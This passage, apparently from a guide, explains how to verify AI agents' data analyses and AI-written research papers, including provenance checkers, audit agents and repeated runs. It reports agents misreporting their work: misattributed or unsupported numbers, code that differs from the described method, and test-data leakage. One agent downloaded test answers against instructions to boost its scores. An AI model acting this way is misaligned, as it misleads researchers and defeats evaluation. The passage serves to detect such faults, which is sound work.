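| Lowest reading | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Highest reading | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Missing readings | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.3 |

The readings from A sum to 28.9 and those from B to 15.5, so the correct average is (28.9 + 15.5) / 11 = 4.0 °C. After the join, each reading from A, the warmer refrigerator, counts twice, and the average becomes (2 × 28.9 + 15.5) / 17 = 4.3 °C. The code produces no error message, because a join normally returns every matching pair. The agent might say only that it "added service information", which is true. The number of rows is the only basic fact about the file that reveals the problem.

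The other rows of the table can reveal different mistakes. If the agent had replaced the missing reading with zero, the lowest reading and the number of missing readings would both have fallen to 0. If it had converted A's readings to Fahrenheit and left B's alone, the highest reading would have jumped to about 44. Many analyses leave out rows for good reason, so a changed row count is not always an error, but the agent should be able to account for every row it added or removed.

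A matching row count does not prove that the values are intact. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) examined how models damage documents when they edit them repeatedly. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage for two weaker models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which mostly altered content. Those tests involved editing documents rather than analysing data, but an agent that rewrites a table could alter values in the same way. Comparing column totals and a few individual rows with an untouched copy of the file would catch many such changes.

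### Computing the result again

The next step is to recompute the headline result from the original file with separately written code. Someone who starts from the AI's cleaned table or copies its method will probably reproduce its mistake, as happened to the analyst who checked the shop's orders. It is safer to choose a method and write down the approximate result expected before reading the AI's explanation. MIDAS also recommends writing down the expected result, and treats a mismatch as a reason to investigate the finding rather than reject it.

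A spreadsheet is enough to check the refrigerator analysis. Averaging the temperature column of the original file gives 4.0 °C, which is too far from the AI's 4.3 °C to be explained by rounding. The analyst can then compare the two calculations step by step. Both have 12 rows after loading the file, but the AI's has 18 after the join, so the join is the step to check.

Software can match numbers in a report to a program's logs automatically, but it would not catch this error. The log also says 4.3.

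A person who cannot write code can ask another model to do the calculation. That model should receive the question and the original file, but not the first model's code or answer. If the two results differ, either could be wrong, or the models could be answering slightly different questions. For example, one model might average all the readings, while the other averages each refrigerator's readings and then averages those two results. Both methods are reasonable, but their results can differ when one refrigerator has more readings.

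### Repeating the AI's analysis

An analyst can also give the AI the same task several times in new sessions. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) did this 480 times with six models, using twelve yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to write code that identified reappointments and tested whether a department's reappointment rate depended on how many appointments it made.

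Results differed between runs even when the model, instructions and settings were the same, and setting the models' randomness to zero did not remove the differences. Most of the differences came from how the models prepared the data. For instance, they put tied records in different orders, which changed which appointment counted as a person's first. They also handled missing department names differently, and some left out files. The estimated relationship was positive in some runs and negative in others. Most runs matched a human analyst's finding of no clear relationship, but a few would have led a reader to report one.

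These models wrote their code once, without seeing its output. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu's *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) used agents that could run code and revise their work, and the conclusions still conflicted. The agents ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, and an AI auditor rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. In the analyses that passed, agents disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis, and in one dataset even about the direction of the effect.

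A single run can therefore make a result look more certain than it is. If five runs give 4.0, 4.3, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.3, the analyst knows that some choice is affecting the answer and can look for it in the code. A majority vote would be a mistake, because the most common choice may be wrong.

Shuffling the data is another way to test an AI's claim that it has found a relationship. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, shuffled each column of a dataset separately. This keeps the values but destroys any relationship between the columns, so an agent that still finds one is not getting it from the data.

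They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets. For each dataset, the agent did 100 analyses of the real data and 100 of the shuffled data, answering on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). The researchers also made changes that should not affect a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns or a sentence suggesting that the answer was yes. They compared the two sets of answers with

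overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

where x is a position on the scale and each f describes how often the agent gave answers near it. An overlap of 0 means that the two sets of answers are completely separate, and 1 means that they are identical.

The researchers accepted a "yes" if the average answer on the real data was reliably above 50 and the overlap was below 0.2. Five datasets met both conditions. For another five, the agent leaned towards "no". The last dataset averaged 55.8 but had an overlap of 0.28, so the agent leaned towards "yes" without clearly distinguishing the data from noise. The 0.2 limit is a choice, and this dataset would have met a looser one. Rewolinski and colleagues also found that the agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusion was.

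Few people will run an analysis 200 times, but a few runs each on real and shuffled data could still reveal a conclusion that does not depend on the data. Shuffling would not help check the refrigerators' average, because reordering a column does not change its average.

### Errors that both calculations share

Agreement between two calculations is reassuring only if they could have gone wrong in different ways. If every run uses the same join, every run will give 4.3. If the sensor in refrigerator A reads half a degree high, the spreadsheet's result and the agent's will both include the error.

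The same applies to missing data. Anyone who reanalysed the Ebola set that lacked Guinea's sequences would probably have reached the same late date for the outbreak.

Using a different model makes some shared errors less likely. Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two companies. But models learn from much of the same text, and Bertran and colleagues warn that they may share blind spots. If two models both count "returned items" as units instead of products, they will give the same wrong number. A person who knows why the shop asked the question is more likely to notice the mistake.

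### When the data fit more than one explanation

Even if everyone agrees on the readings, recomputing the average will not show why refrigerator A warmed at 09:30. An open door and an automatic defrost cycle are both consistent with the readings.

Fa and Culjak argue that when an agent writes software, repeated attempts narrow the possibilities because each failed test eliminates a wrong version. But when an agent analyses a fixed dataset, it can keep changing the exclusions, the adjustments and the statistical model, and each version that looks reasonable adds another plausible account. They argue that only probing nature, through experiments, controls and replications, reliably narrows the possibilities. Until someone does that, they would treat an agent's findings in the empirical sciences as hypotheses.

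The available data can't distinguish between competing explanations that predict the same values throughout. But the data often include a case where the predictions differ. Suppose a hospital refrigerator's warming could be caused by door openings or by the defrost cycle. The defrost cycle runs on a schedule, including at night when nobody opens the door, so last month's log might show whether the refrigerator warms at regular intervals. Eulig's regime-shift test refuted an agent's explanation in the same way, using a simulation run the agent already had. If the old log shows no clear pattern, the hospital needs a new measurement, such as one from a sensor on the door.

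Fa and Culjak's proposal also relies partly on existing data. They want any agent that produces a claim to look for ways to refute it as well. They cite the example of POPPER, a system that designs a series of such tests and runs them on stored databases. In a comparison, it tested hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in much less time. Fa and Culjak stress that POPPER does no physical experiments. But if tests on stored data can refute a claim, researchers can rule out some claims without new experiments.

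The disagreement in their vitamin D example is easier to resolve than it first appears. The two agents used different methods largely because they were instructed to. One had to use the survey's sampling weights, which make the participants represent the American population, and adjust for factors such as income and education. The other had to ignore the survey's design and adjust for little more than age and sex. Even without new data, someone who wants an estimate for the whole population has good reason to prefer the weighted analysis.

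The two analyses also agree that any association is small. Even at the ends of their intervals, a difference of 50 nmol/L in vitamin D corresponds to about a third of a point on a 27-point depression scale. Neither analysis can show whether vitamin D affects mood, whether depressed people spend less time in the sun, or whether poor health causes both low vitamin D and depression. To find out, researchers would need something like a trial that gives vitamin D to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

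For other questions, the existing data may be enough. The five datasets that passed Rewolinski and colleagues' checks support the conclusion that a relationship exists, but not a conclusion about its cause. One of them concerns whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. When 29 teams of human researchers analyzed a dataset on the same question, 20 found significant evidence that referees do, and nine did not. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents one team's documented method and let them depart from it where they saw a reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. Specifying the method removed much of the disagreement without new data, but it could not show that the team had chosen the best method.

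Agents can also reach opposite conclusions from the results of a randomized experiment. Another of Bertran and colleagues' datasets came from a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, in which the tasks programmers could do with AI were chosen at random. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 66 percentage points between agents told to be sceptical and agents told to hunt for support, the largest gap among the three datasets. The auditor's checks reduced the gap but did not close it. The instructions to hunt for support were deliberately extreme, and milder hints had much less effect.

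## Tracing each reported number to the result it describes

Suppose an agent's report gives 4.8 °C as the average temperature of refrigerator B. An analyst recomputes the average from the original file and gets 3.1 °C. The 4.8 is the correct average for refrigerator A, misattributed to B.

Recomputing exposes this kind of error, but a research paper may contain hundreds of numbers, some from experiments that ran for hours. Comparing each number with the existing records is quicker, and software can do part of it.

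### Checks that need only the paper

The first programs of this kind had no access to the researchers' records. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes statcheck, which looks for contradictions within a psychology paper. These papers usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Because the first two determine the third, statcheck can find results written in the standard format, recalculate each p-value and compare it with the reported one.

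Statcheck has to allow for rounding when it recalculates p-values. If a paper reports t(28) = 2.0 and p < .05, the recalculated p-value is .055, which looks like an error. But a value reported as 2.0 could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from .0613 down to .0498, so statcheck doesn't flag the result.

Nuijten and colleagues ran Statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers with significance tests had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic and degrees of freedom, and one in eight had an error that may have changed the conclusion. Statcheck misses most results in tables, and it can wrongly flag p-values adjusted for multiple tests. When it finds a real inconsistency, a reader without the data often can't tell which of the three values is wrong.

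Using statcheck still seems to help. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compares two journals that adopted the program with two similar journals that did not. Inconsistencies fell more steeply at the journals that adopted it. Those journals were not chosen at random, so other changes may have contributed.

Brown and Heathers's GRIM test, from 2017, does something similar for averages. If 20 people each give a rating in whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible.

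Neither method can catch the refrigerator error. An average of 4.8 °C is possible for refrigerator B's five readings, so GRIM would not flag it. If an agent copies a complete test result from the wrong experiment, the test statistic and the p-value still agree, so statcheck would not flag the result either. Finding such errors requires the run record.

### Real values in the wrong place

The *Into the Unknown* test counted AI-written papers whose numbers contradicted the evidence, but it did not separate fabricated numbers from misattributed ones. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined the papers and the agents' files to find out which kind was more common.

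The researchers searched by hand for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Of these, 45 were settings or other numbers that did not report a result. Of the remaining 211, 158 were traceable and 53 were unsupported. For 47 of the 53, the value existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment, measure or run. The other six did not appear as results anywhere. The sample contained more traceable numbers than a typical paper would, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers had a wrong source.

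The same mistakes kept recurring.

| Mistake | In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| Wrong method | A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | A score of 0.99920 for the method it was meant to beat |
| Wrong summary | An average over three runs | The value from one run |
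| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for the control | An error of 0.1437 for a different part of the experiment |
| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a configuration file |

Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier publications, and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing without saving the work, so the missing numbers are not necessarily fabricated.

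The original grading of the papers also suggests that careless reporting was more common than deliberate cheating. Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted the graders' criteria by type and found that papers failed 52% of those on whether the text matched the code, 38% of those on whether numbers were traceable, and only 1% of those on results typed directly into the code. In typical failures, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

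### Why finding the number is not enough

Searching the agent's files for each reported value is an obvious automatic check, but it rarely catches unsupported numbers. In the labelled samples, it found every traceable number but also accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured this by shifting reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, so that 0.4583 would become 0.4590. Of these altered values, 88% still matched something in the files.

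That result also weakens the finding about misattribution. A fabricated number would probably match some entry by chance, and the labelling rules would then count it as having a wrong source. The 1.57 seconds in a timing log looks like one of these chance matches. The 0.9992 is much less likely to be one, because it agrees to four digits and measures the same quantity for a competing method. The researchers describe matches with unrelated lines as rare, so misattribution was probably still the main problem in these papers, but the 81% is more likely to be too high than too low.

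### How the checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that looks for a number's source as well as its value. It uses no AI model, so the same files always give the same result.

The program first collects the numbers in the paper that have at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. It stores each number with the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, with the row label, column heading and caption.

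It then does the same for the agent's result files and logs, where the context is the entry name, column heading or log line, and the file's name and location. The program ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number the agent typed there doesn't show that an experiment produced it. It also skips long lists of raw data, which rarely contain the summary figures that a paper reports.

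**Matching the value.** A reported number v with d decimal places matches a recorded value u if

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

One agent reported that a quantity called the half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. This figure has four decimal places, so the recorded value may differ by up to 0.00005. An entry of 0.87487 differs by 0.00003 and matches. For percentages, the program also compares the reported number with the recorded value multiplied by 100, so 8.04% can match 0.0804.

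**Comparing the context.** The program scores every match by how many words the two contexts share:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

C is the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper, and E is the set that describes the entry in the file. The top of the fraction counts the words the two sets share, and |C ∪ E| counts all the different words in both. For example, if the paper's context has nine words, the entry has four and they share three, the two sets contain ten different words, and the score is 3 / (√10 × √9) = 0.32. An entry with a long, general description scores lower because it adds many words that the paper's context lacks. The number's final score, S, is the highest score among its matches.

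**Testing decoys.** A good score can still be luck when a file holds hundreds of similar results under similar names. The program therefore changes the reported number slightly and repeats the search with the same context. It shifts the last decimal place by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in each direction, so the decoys for 0.8749 run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. It then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / (1 + number of decoys)

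If none of the ten decoys scores as high as the real number, p is 1/11, or 0.09. If one does, p is 2/11, or 0.18.

The program certifies a number if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. With ten decoys, the p threshold requires the number to beat all of them. The program calls a number untraced if no entry outside the raw data matches it. Every other number is unattributed, meaning that the value exists but the program could not establish where it came from.

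The entropy figure of 0.8749 matched two entries. The program certified it because the better match, "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38 and no decoy scored as high. The reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, and a simple search would have accepted it. The program left it unattributed because its best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, just under the limit. The people who labelled the numbers agreed with the program in both cases. They traced the first number to its source and found that the second was not the result the sentence described.

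### How far to trust the verdicts

The program certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable (92%, 95% interval 84% to 97%). The researchers set the two limits before anyone labelled a number, so they could not have adjusted them to suit the labels. The program did about as well on eight papers they held out until its rules were final, where 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

The labels are fairly reliable too, although both labellers were on the research team. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled. But when one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all towards a wrong source, so some numbers in the first sample may have been counted as traceable when they were not.

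The seven errors show that the program compares words without checking what they mean. Suppose the report describes 4.8 °C as the mean temperature of refrigerator B, but the agent's file lists 4.8 as the mean temperature of refrigerator A. The two contexts have four words each and share three. The score is 3 / (√5 × √4) = 0.67, far above the limit of 0.12. The decoys would probably score lower, and the program would then certify the misattributed number.

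The program also cannot tell whether a certified number comes from a faulty sensor or experiment.

Its bigger weakness is that it certifies so few numbers. After weighting, it certified 23% of the reported results in the papers that the researchers had kept aside. Most of the uncertified numbers were not wrong. Across both labelled samples, 80 of the 126 numbers that the program failed to certify were traceable.

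The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the program had missed. For 13, it found the right entry but the score fell just short, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and therefore many other words. For six, a decoy scored as well as the real value, and for 18, the wrong entry scored highest. Lowering the limits would recover more of these numbers, but it would also let more false ones through.

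Missing records cause the same difficulty in other audits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, sorted the claims of several AI research systems into those that the records supported, those that they contradicted and those that nobody could check. Among 171 claims based on experiments from three systems that the team was comparing with its own, the records contradicted six and were insufficient to decide 52. Reporting only a combined failure rate of 34% would make these claims look much worse than the evidence justifies.

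An agent can make its numbers easier to trace by noting their sources as it writes. In *ScientistOne* (2026), the agent tags each number with a line of the experiment log.

### Adding a language model

A language model can also check whether an entry fits a sentence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the human labellers' instructions, the passage from the paper and their program's three best matches. The model recognized 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the program did. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the program accepted seven. The model was weakest on the most common error, a wrong source, which accounted for all 19.

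The two methods work better together. The researchers compared them on 129 numbers they had not used to tune any method. Their figures imply the following breakdown.

| Program | Language model | Numbers | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | Accepted | 52 | 51 |
| Certified | Did not accept | 5 | 0 |
| Not certified | Accepted | 50 | 40 |
| Not certified | Did not accept | 22 | 3 |

When the program and the model both accepted a number, it was almost always traceable. All five numbers that the program accepted and the model did not were unsupported, which suggests that a person should check such disagreements first, although five cases are very few. When only the model accepted a number, it was right four times out of five, which is good enough to decide what to check next but not to confirm the number. The model can consider only the entries that the program finds, so a poor search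 limits both.

The researchers also tried a simpler AI model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. At about the same precision as the program, it certified 21 of the 129 numbers, compared with the program's 57. The names in result files are often abbreviations such as "rel_l2_std", where the last three letters distinguish a standard deviation from an average, and a general measure of similarity can easily fail to capture that difference.

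### Comparing agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the program on every paper it could process within their computing limits, which gave 14,577 numbers from 99 papers. The last column of the table shows how often each agent's papers failed the original grader's criteria about numbers.

| Agent's model | Papers checked | Average share of numbers certified | Grader's number criteria failed |
|---|---|---|---|
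| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 62.8% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 17.3% | 58.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 16.7% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 13.8% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 11.5% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 8.6% | 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 8.2% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 7.8% | 55.6% |

The researchers argue that the gap between the two OpenAI models and the rest reflects how traceable their numbers are, not how easily the program can read their files. In the labelled samples, the program had certified 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's traceable numbers and 49% of the other models'.

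But those samples deliberately included extra certified numbers, so the two rates are hard to interpret. The figures for GPT-6 Astra also suggest the opposite. If the program certified about 76% of its numbers and was correct about 92% of the time, it must have recognized at least 70% of the traceable ones, roughly twice its usual rate. GPT-6 Astra's files were therefore easier for the program to match, perhaps because the agent named its results with the same words it later used in the paper. Clear names help anyone checking the work, but they do not make the numbers more accurate.

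Claude Opus 5.5 scored well with the grader but poorly with the program, even though 99% of its values appeared somewhere in its files. The grader applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper, so it may have checked mainly the headline results. When the researchers read 14 of the uncertified numbers, they found that some were traceable but were in sentences with many figures, while the agent had calculated others as it wrote and never saved them. The researchers suggest that the agent's headline numbers are right and the rest are less traceable, but they would need a larger labelled sample to confirm this.

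### A second grader

GPT-6 Astra, the original grader, also wrote some of the papers and got the best results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 on integrity, compared with GPT-6 Astra's six. It passed seven papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

Each grader was consistent when it judged the same paper again, so most of these differences are not random. No human decided the disputed cases, so nobody knows which grader was closer to the truth. A reader can therefore learn little from a single AI grader's pass rate without knowing which grader produced it.

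The order of the companies was more stable. Both graders found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's and then those running on models with downloadable weights. Since the second grader, Claude Opus 5.5, was an Anthropic model, OpenAI's lead does not seem to result only from GPT-6 Astra's bias towards its own company. Claude Opus 5.5 may have graded Anthropic's papers more leniently. The share of criteria it failed was 8.6 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's for those papers, compared with 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's. With only 30 papers, this difference could be chance. The two graders also ran in different software, which may have affected their verdicts.

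### Correct numbers for a different method

A number can come from the experiment a paper cites and still mislead if that experiment did not use the method the paper describes. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 96 reports by AI research agents together with their code. When the researchers and their agents ran the code, 33 of the projects reproduced the reported numbers. In eight of those 33, the code did not match the report.

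In one project, an agent reported that it had reduced a prediction error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 by giving the model a new kind of input, but the code that produced the result used a different technique. Someone who only reran the code would have confirmed the number without testing the method in the report. Other projects let the test answers leak into training, which can make a method look better than it is.

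To find such cases, Shen and colleagues built ReAgent, a system that both reads and runs the code. It caught seven of the eight by reading the code. For 71% of the projects, it agreed with the human reviewers both on whether the code matched the report and on whether the numbers could be reproduced. That is twice the rate of a general coding agent, but ReAgent's reports still need checking.

Running the code can also raise a false alarm. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66 because a file that should have contained a trained model held a web page, so it could run only the last part of the procedure. ReAgent recorded the check as blocked instead of calling the reported number wrong.

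### Audit agents

Many statements in a report have no number to search for, such as a claim that the agent tested its method on separate data. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) use language models to check these statements too. Their research system, DiscoveryAgent, saves every request, result and version of its code as it works. An audit agent can read these records but not change them, and a scientist can ask it why the system ran an analysis or which record supports a sentence in the report.

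The researchers tested audit agents on reports about classifying stars whose brightness varies. They took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report and altered 25 of them to make the work look better, for instance by raising a score, deleting a limitation or inventing a validation step. They did this five times with different selections. An audit agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol then had to pick out the altered claims. The researchers measured its success as

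F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged claims that were really altered and R is the share of altered claims that the agent flagged. With the saved records, the audit agent scored 0.965 out of a possible 1. When it saw only the report, it scored 0.268. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the records the agent mostly failed to flag the altered claims.

Audits of two other systems' records were less successful. In the records from Kosmos, Edison Scientific's research agent, only three of six attempts caught a figure that the researchers had raised from 44.3% to 58.7%. The data summary only pointed to another file that contained the true value. In the records of an ordinary coding agent, all three attempts missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the records but scattered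 across separate experiments.

These altered claims were probably easier to catch than an agent's own mistakes, because the researchers changed the reports after the work was finished and the records still held the correct version. When an agent miscalculates a figure, the records may contain the same wrong value as the report.

Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help people. The team inserted 36 errors into an AI-written paper and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to look for errors in it. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the saved records and an audit agent. The first group found an average of 0.25 inserted errors per person, and the second found 3.5.

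The difference is large, but the first group was not allowed to use any AI tools. An ordinary coding assistant might have helped them nearly as much, so the test does not show how much of the benefit came from the saved records. Even with an audit agent, the average participant found fewer than a tenth of the inserted errors. One audit agent also wrongly reported a numerical error in the paper, then withdrew the claim after a participant pointed to a figure that supported the original statement.

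Audit agents also found problems that nobody had planted. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had to identify families of related genes. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" became one family. Many of those genes are unrelated, and the mistake undermined that round's conclusion.

In another project, DiscoveryAgent had to predict how mutations affect proteins, without access to the answers in the test set. An audit agent noticed that the system was using stored predictions and traced them to a file of test data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded against instructions. Checking the reported scores against the logs would not have revealed this, because the scores could match the logs exactly. The records showed when the download happened, so the researchers could return to the state saved at the end of round 5, tighten the restrictions and rerun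 the later rounds.

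## Deciding whether the AI or the measurement is wrong

Some disagreements remain after all of these checks. The agent opened the right file, computed the average correctly and reported it accurately, but it still concludes that one of the readings can't be true. Sometimes it is right, but rejecting a recorded value requires evidence about how it was recorded. Searching for that evidence in a fixed order is faster.

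Suppose an agent rejects the refrigerator's 6.8 °C reading at 09:30.

1. Is this the original record? The logger's own memory may differ from the spreadsheet that someone exported from it.
2. Are the units and labels right? The column should be in degrees Celsius and should belong to this refrigerator.
3. Did the instrument work? The sensor should read 0 °C in melting ice. If it reads 0.5 °C there, it probably reads about half a degree high in the refrigerator too.
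4. Is the analysis right? Here the analyst recomputes the result from the original file.
5. Is the explanation right? Only now is it worth arguing about the door and the compressor.

The order matters because an early mistake invalidates the later steps. If the column belongs to another refrigerator, even a correct recomputation describes the wrong machine. Checking the file and its labels also takes minutes, while testing an explanation may require a new experiment.

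Drug makers follow a similar procedure when a laboratory test puts a batch outside its permitted limits, since either the batch or the test could be at fault. Graham (2018), an inspector for the British medicines regulator, writes in *Out of Specification Guidance* that the most common failing is to dismiss such a result based on theories without real evidence. Outsourced Pharma (2022) summarizes the American rules, under which an analyst who notices an obvious error should document it immediately and stop the test if they expect to invalidate the result later. Otherwise, they could wait to see whether the result was convenient before deciding whether the error counted.

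### Records that are copies

The first two questions catch more errors than one might expect, because much of what people call "the data" is a copy. *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (2026) gives examples from a database of the temperatures below which materials conduct electricity without resistance. The database once listed 109 K for ordinary iron selenide, which superconducts only below about 8 K. The 109 K came from the source, but it was for a layer of iron selenide one molecule thick on a special base. Another entry listed 39 K for one compound, when the source paragraph gave that temperature for a different compound.

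The database also listed 288 K for LaH10, a hydrogen-rich compound. That figure came from a calculation, and experiments have found about 250 K. An AI result that differed from the entry would have conflicted with another model's prediction. The database now labels computed values as computed.

Unit errors are often easy to recognize once someone looks. Auditors of *ORCHID* (2026), a collection of published thermodynamic data, found whole tables of Celsius temperatures stored as kelvin, an error of 273 degrees. Other unit errors are harder to spot because the original paper contains them. *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery* (2026) describes a paper whose plot matches its stated conductivity only in siemens per metre. The plot shows the natural logarithm of conductivity times temperature, which is 5.54 in those units but would be 0.93 in siemens per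 centimetre. A reader who trusted the wrong label would get the conductivity wrong by a factor of 100.

### Comparing two values with known uncertainties

If the record and its labels hold up, the next step is to ask whether the two values really disagree. Suppose a laboratory measures a liquid's boiling point as 71.8 °C and a model predicts 68.0 °C. The standard uncertainties, each one standard deviation, are 0.5 for the measurement and 1.5 for the prediction. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, combines independent uncertainties by adding their squares and taking the square root:

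u = √(0.5² + 1.5²) = √2.5 = 1.58

The values differ by 3.8 degrees, so the difference is

3.8 / 1.58 = 2.4

times the combined uncertainty. If both uncertainties were accurate and nothing had gone wrong, a gap this large would occur about once in 60 comparisons. That is a good reason to look for a fault, but the formula treats the two values alike and can't show which one has it.

The comparison depends on what "±" means in each source. NIST, the American standards institute, gives the uncertainties in its table of boiling points at a confidence level of about 95%, so they are roughly twice the standard uncertainty. If the model's ±1.5 were also given at that level, its standard uncertainty would be 0.75 and the ratio would rise from 2.4 to 4.2.

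When two values agree within their uncertainties, it makes sense to combine them. The precision-weighted average gives each value a weight of one divided by its squared uncertainty:

(71.8/0.5² + 68.0/1.5²) / (1/0.5² + 1/1.5²) = (4 × 71.8 + 0.444 × 68.0) / 4.444 = 71.4

The measurement's standard uncertainty is a third of the prediction's, so the measurement gets nine times the weight in the average. The weighted average has a standard uncertainty of 0.47, slightly lower than that of the measurement alone.

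With a ratio of 2.4, however, averaging is risky. If the thermometer is faulty and the liquid really boils at 68.0 °C, the average is wrong by more than three degrees and its small uncertainty is misleading. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* includes cautions about averaging, which can hide one bad result among several good ones. It is better to find the fault before averaging.

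### Why the formula often fails for language models

Deciding whether the AI or the measurement is wrong depends heavily on how uncertain the AI's answer is. A language model will usually give an uncertainty when asked, but there is no reason to trust that number unless someone has compared the model's past answers with the truth.

| Model's true standard uncertainty (°C) | Difference divided by combined uncertainty |
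|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 4.0 | 0.9 |

In the last row there is no disagreement to explain.

An analyst could measure the uncertainty in the model's predictions by having it predict the boiling points of 50 liquids with well-established values and checking its typical error. The result would apply only to similar liquids. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) report in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* that language models invent chemical facts mostly about obscure substances, where their confidence is also least reliable.

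The test would also have to use values that the model had not memorized, which is difficult. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) examines how frontier models retrieve published molecular properties, including boiling points, down to the individual digits. A model that has memorized a handbook will appear very accurate on the liquids listed there and will repeat the handbook's misprints.

Memorization also breaks the assumption that the two values are independent. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the combined uncertainty becomes

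u = √(u₁² + u₂² − 2ρu₁u₂)

and the best weights change too. In the boiling-point example, the model's weight falls to zero when ρ reaches 0.5/1.5, or one third. Beyond that, its estimate no longer deserves a positive weight, even though it may look like a second opinion. The extreme case is an agent that has read the laboratory's result before giving its own estimate. Agreement then means very little.

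### Using error rates

An analyst who has no reliable uncertainties may still know roughly how often each source fails. Let s be the sensor's failure rate and a the AI's error rate, and assume that the failures are independent. If exactly one of them is wrong, the probability that it is the sensor is

s(1 − a) / [s(1 − a) + a(1 − s)]

If the sensor fails 1% of the time and the AI errs 10% of the time, then in 1,000 comparisons the sensor alone will be wrong 9 times and the AI alone 99 times. The sensor is therefore at fault in 9 of 108 disagreements, or about 8%. If the sensor instead fails 20% of the time and the AI errs 2% of the time, the counts are 196 and 16, and the sensor is at fault in about 92% of disagreements.

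Some real databases have error rates like the poor sensor's. *LitMOF* (2025) used AI agents to check 128,699 crystal structures in a database of metal-organic frameworks, which are porous materials. Its classifier found no error in 72.6% of them, and most of the problems in the rest involved hydrogen atoms. If that is right, an AI with a 10% error rate would be correct in about 77% of its disagreements with the database. The classifier also makes errors, so the true figure could be noticeably different.

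The error rates have to match the kind of case being judged. The models in *CounterCount* miscounted 8% of normal pictures but about half of the altered ones, because they tended to report what is usually there. A surprising reading is like an altered picture. Suppose the AI errs on 50% of surprising readings and the sensor fails 1% of the time. The sensor is then at fault in only 1% of the disagreements about those readings, compared with 8% if the AI erred at its average rate.

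Someone also has to measure the AI's error rate. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes giving an AI a verified laboratory record and versions of it with a planted error. The pilot used the synthesis of adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. One altered record gives a product mass of 4.80 g instead of 2.20 g, which implies an impossible yield of 121%. Another, with an error that is harder to catch, lists about a quarter of the hydrogen peroxide needed to make the reported amount of product. The unaltered record is just as important, because an AI that objects to everything would catch every planted error.

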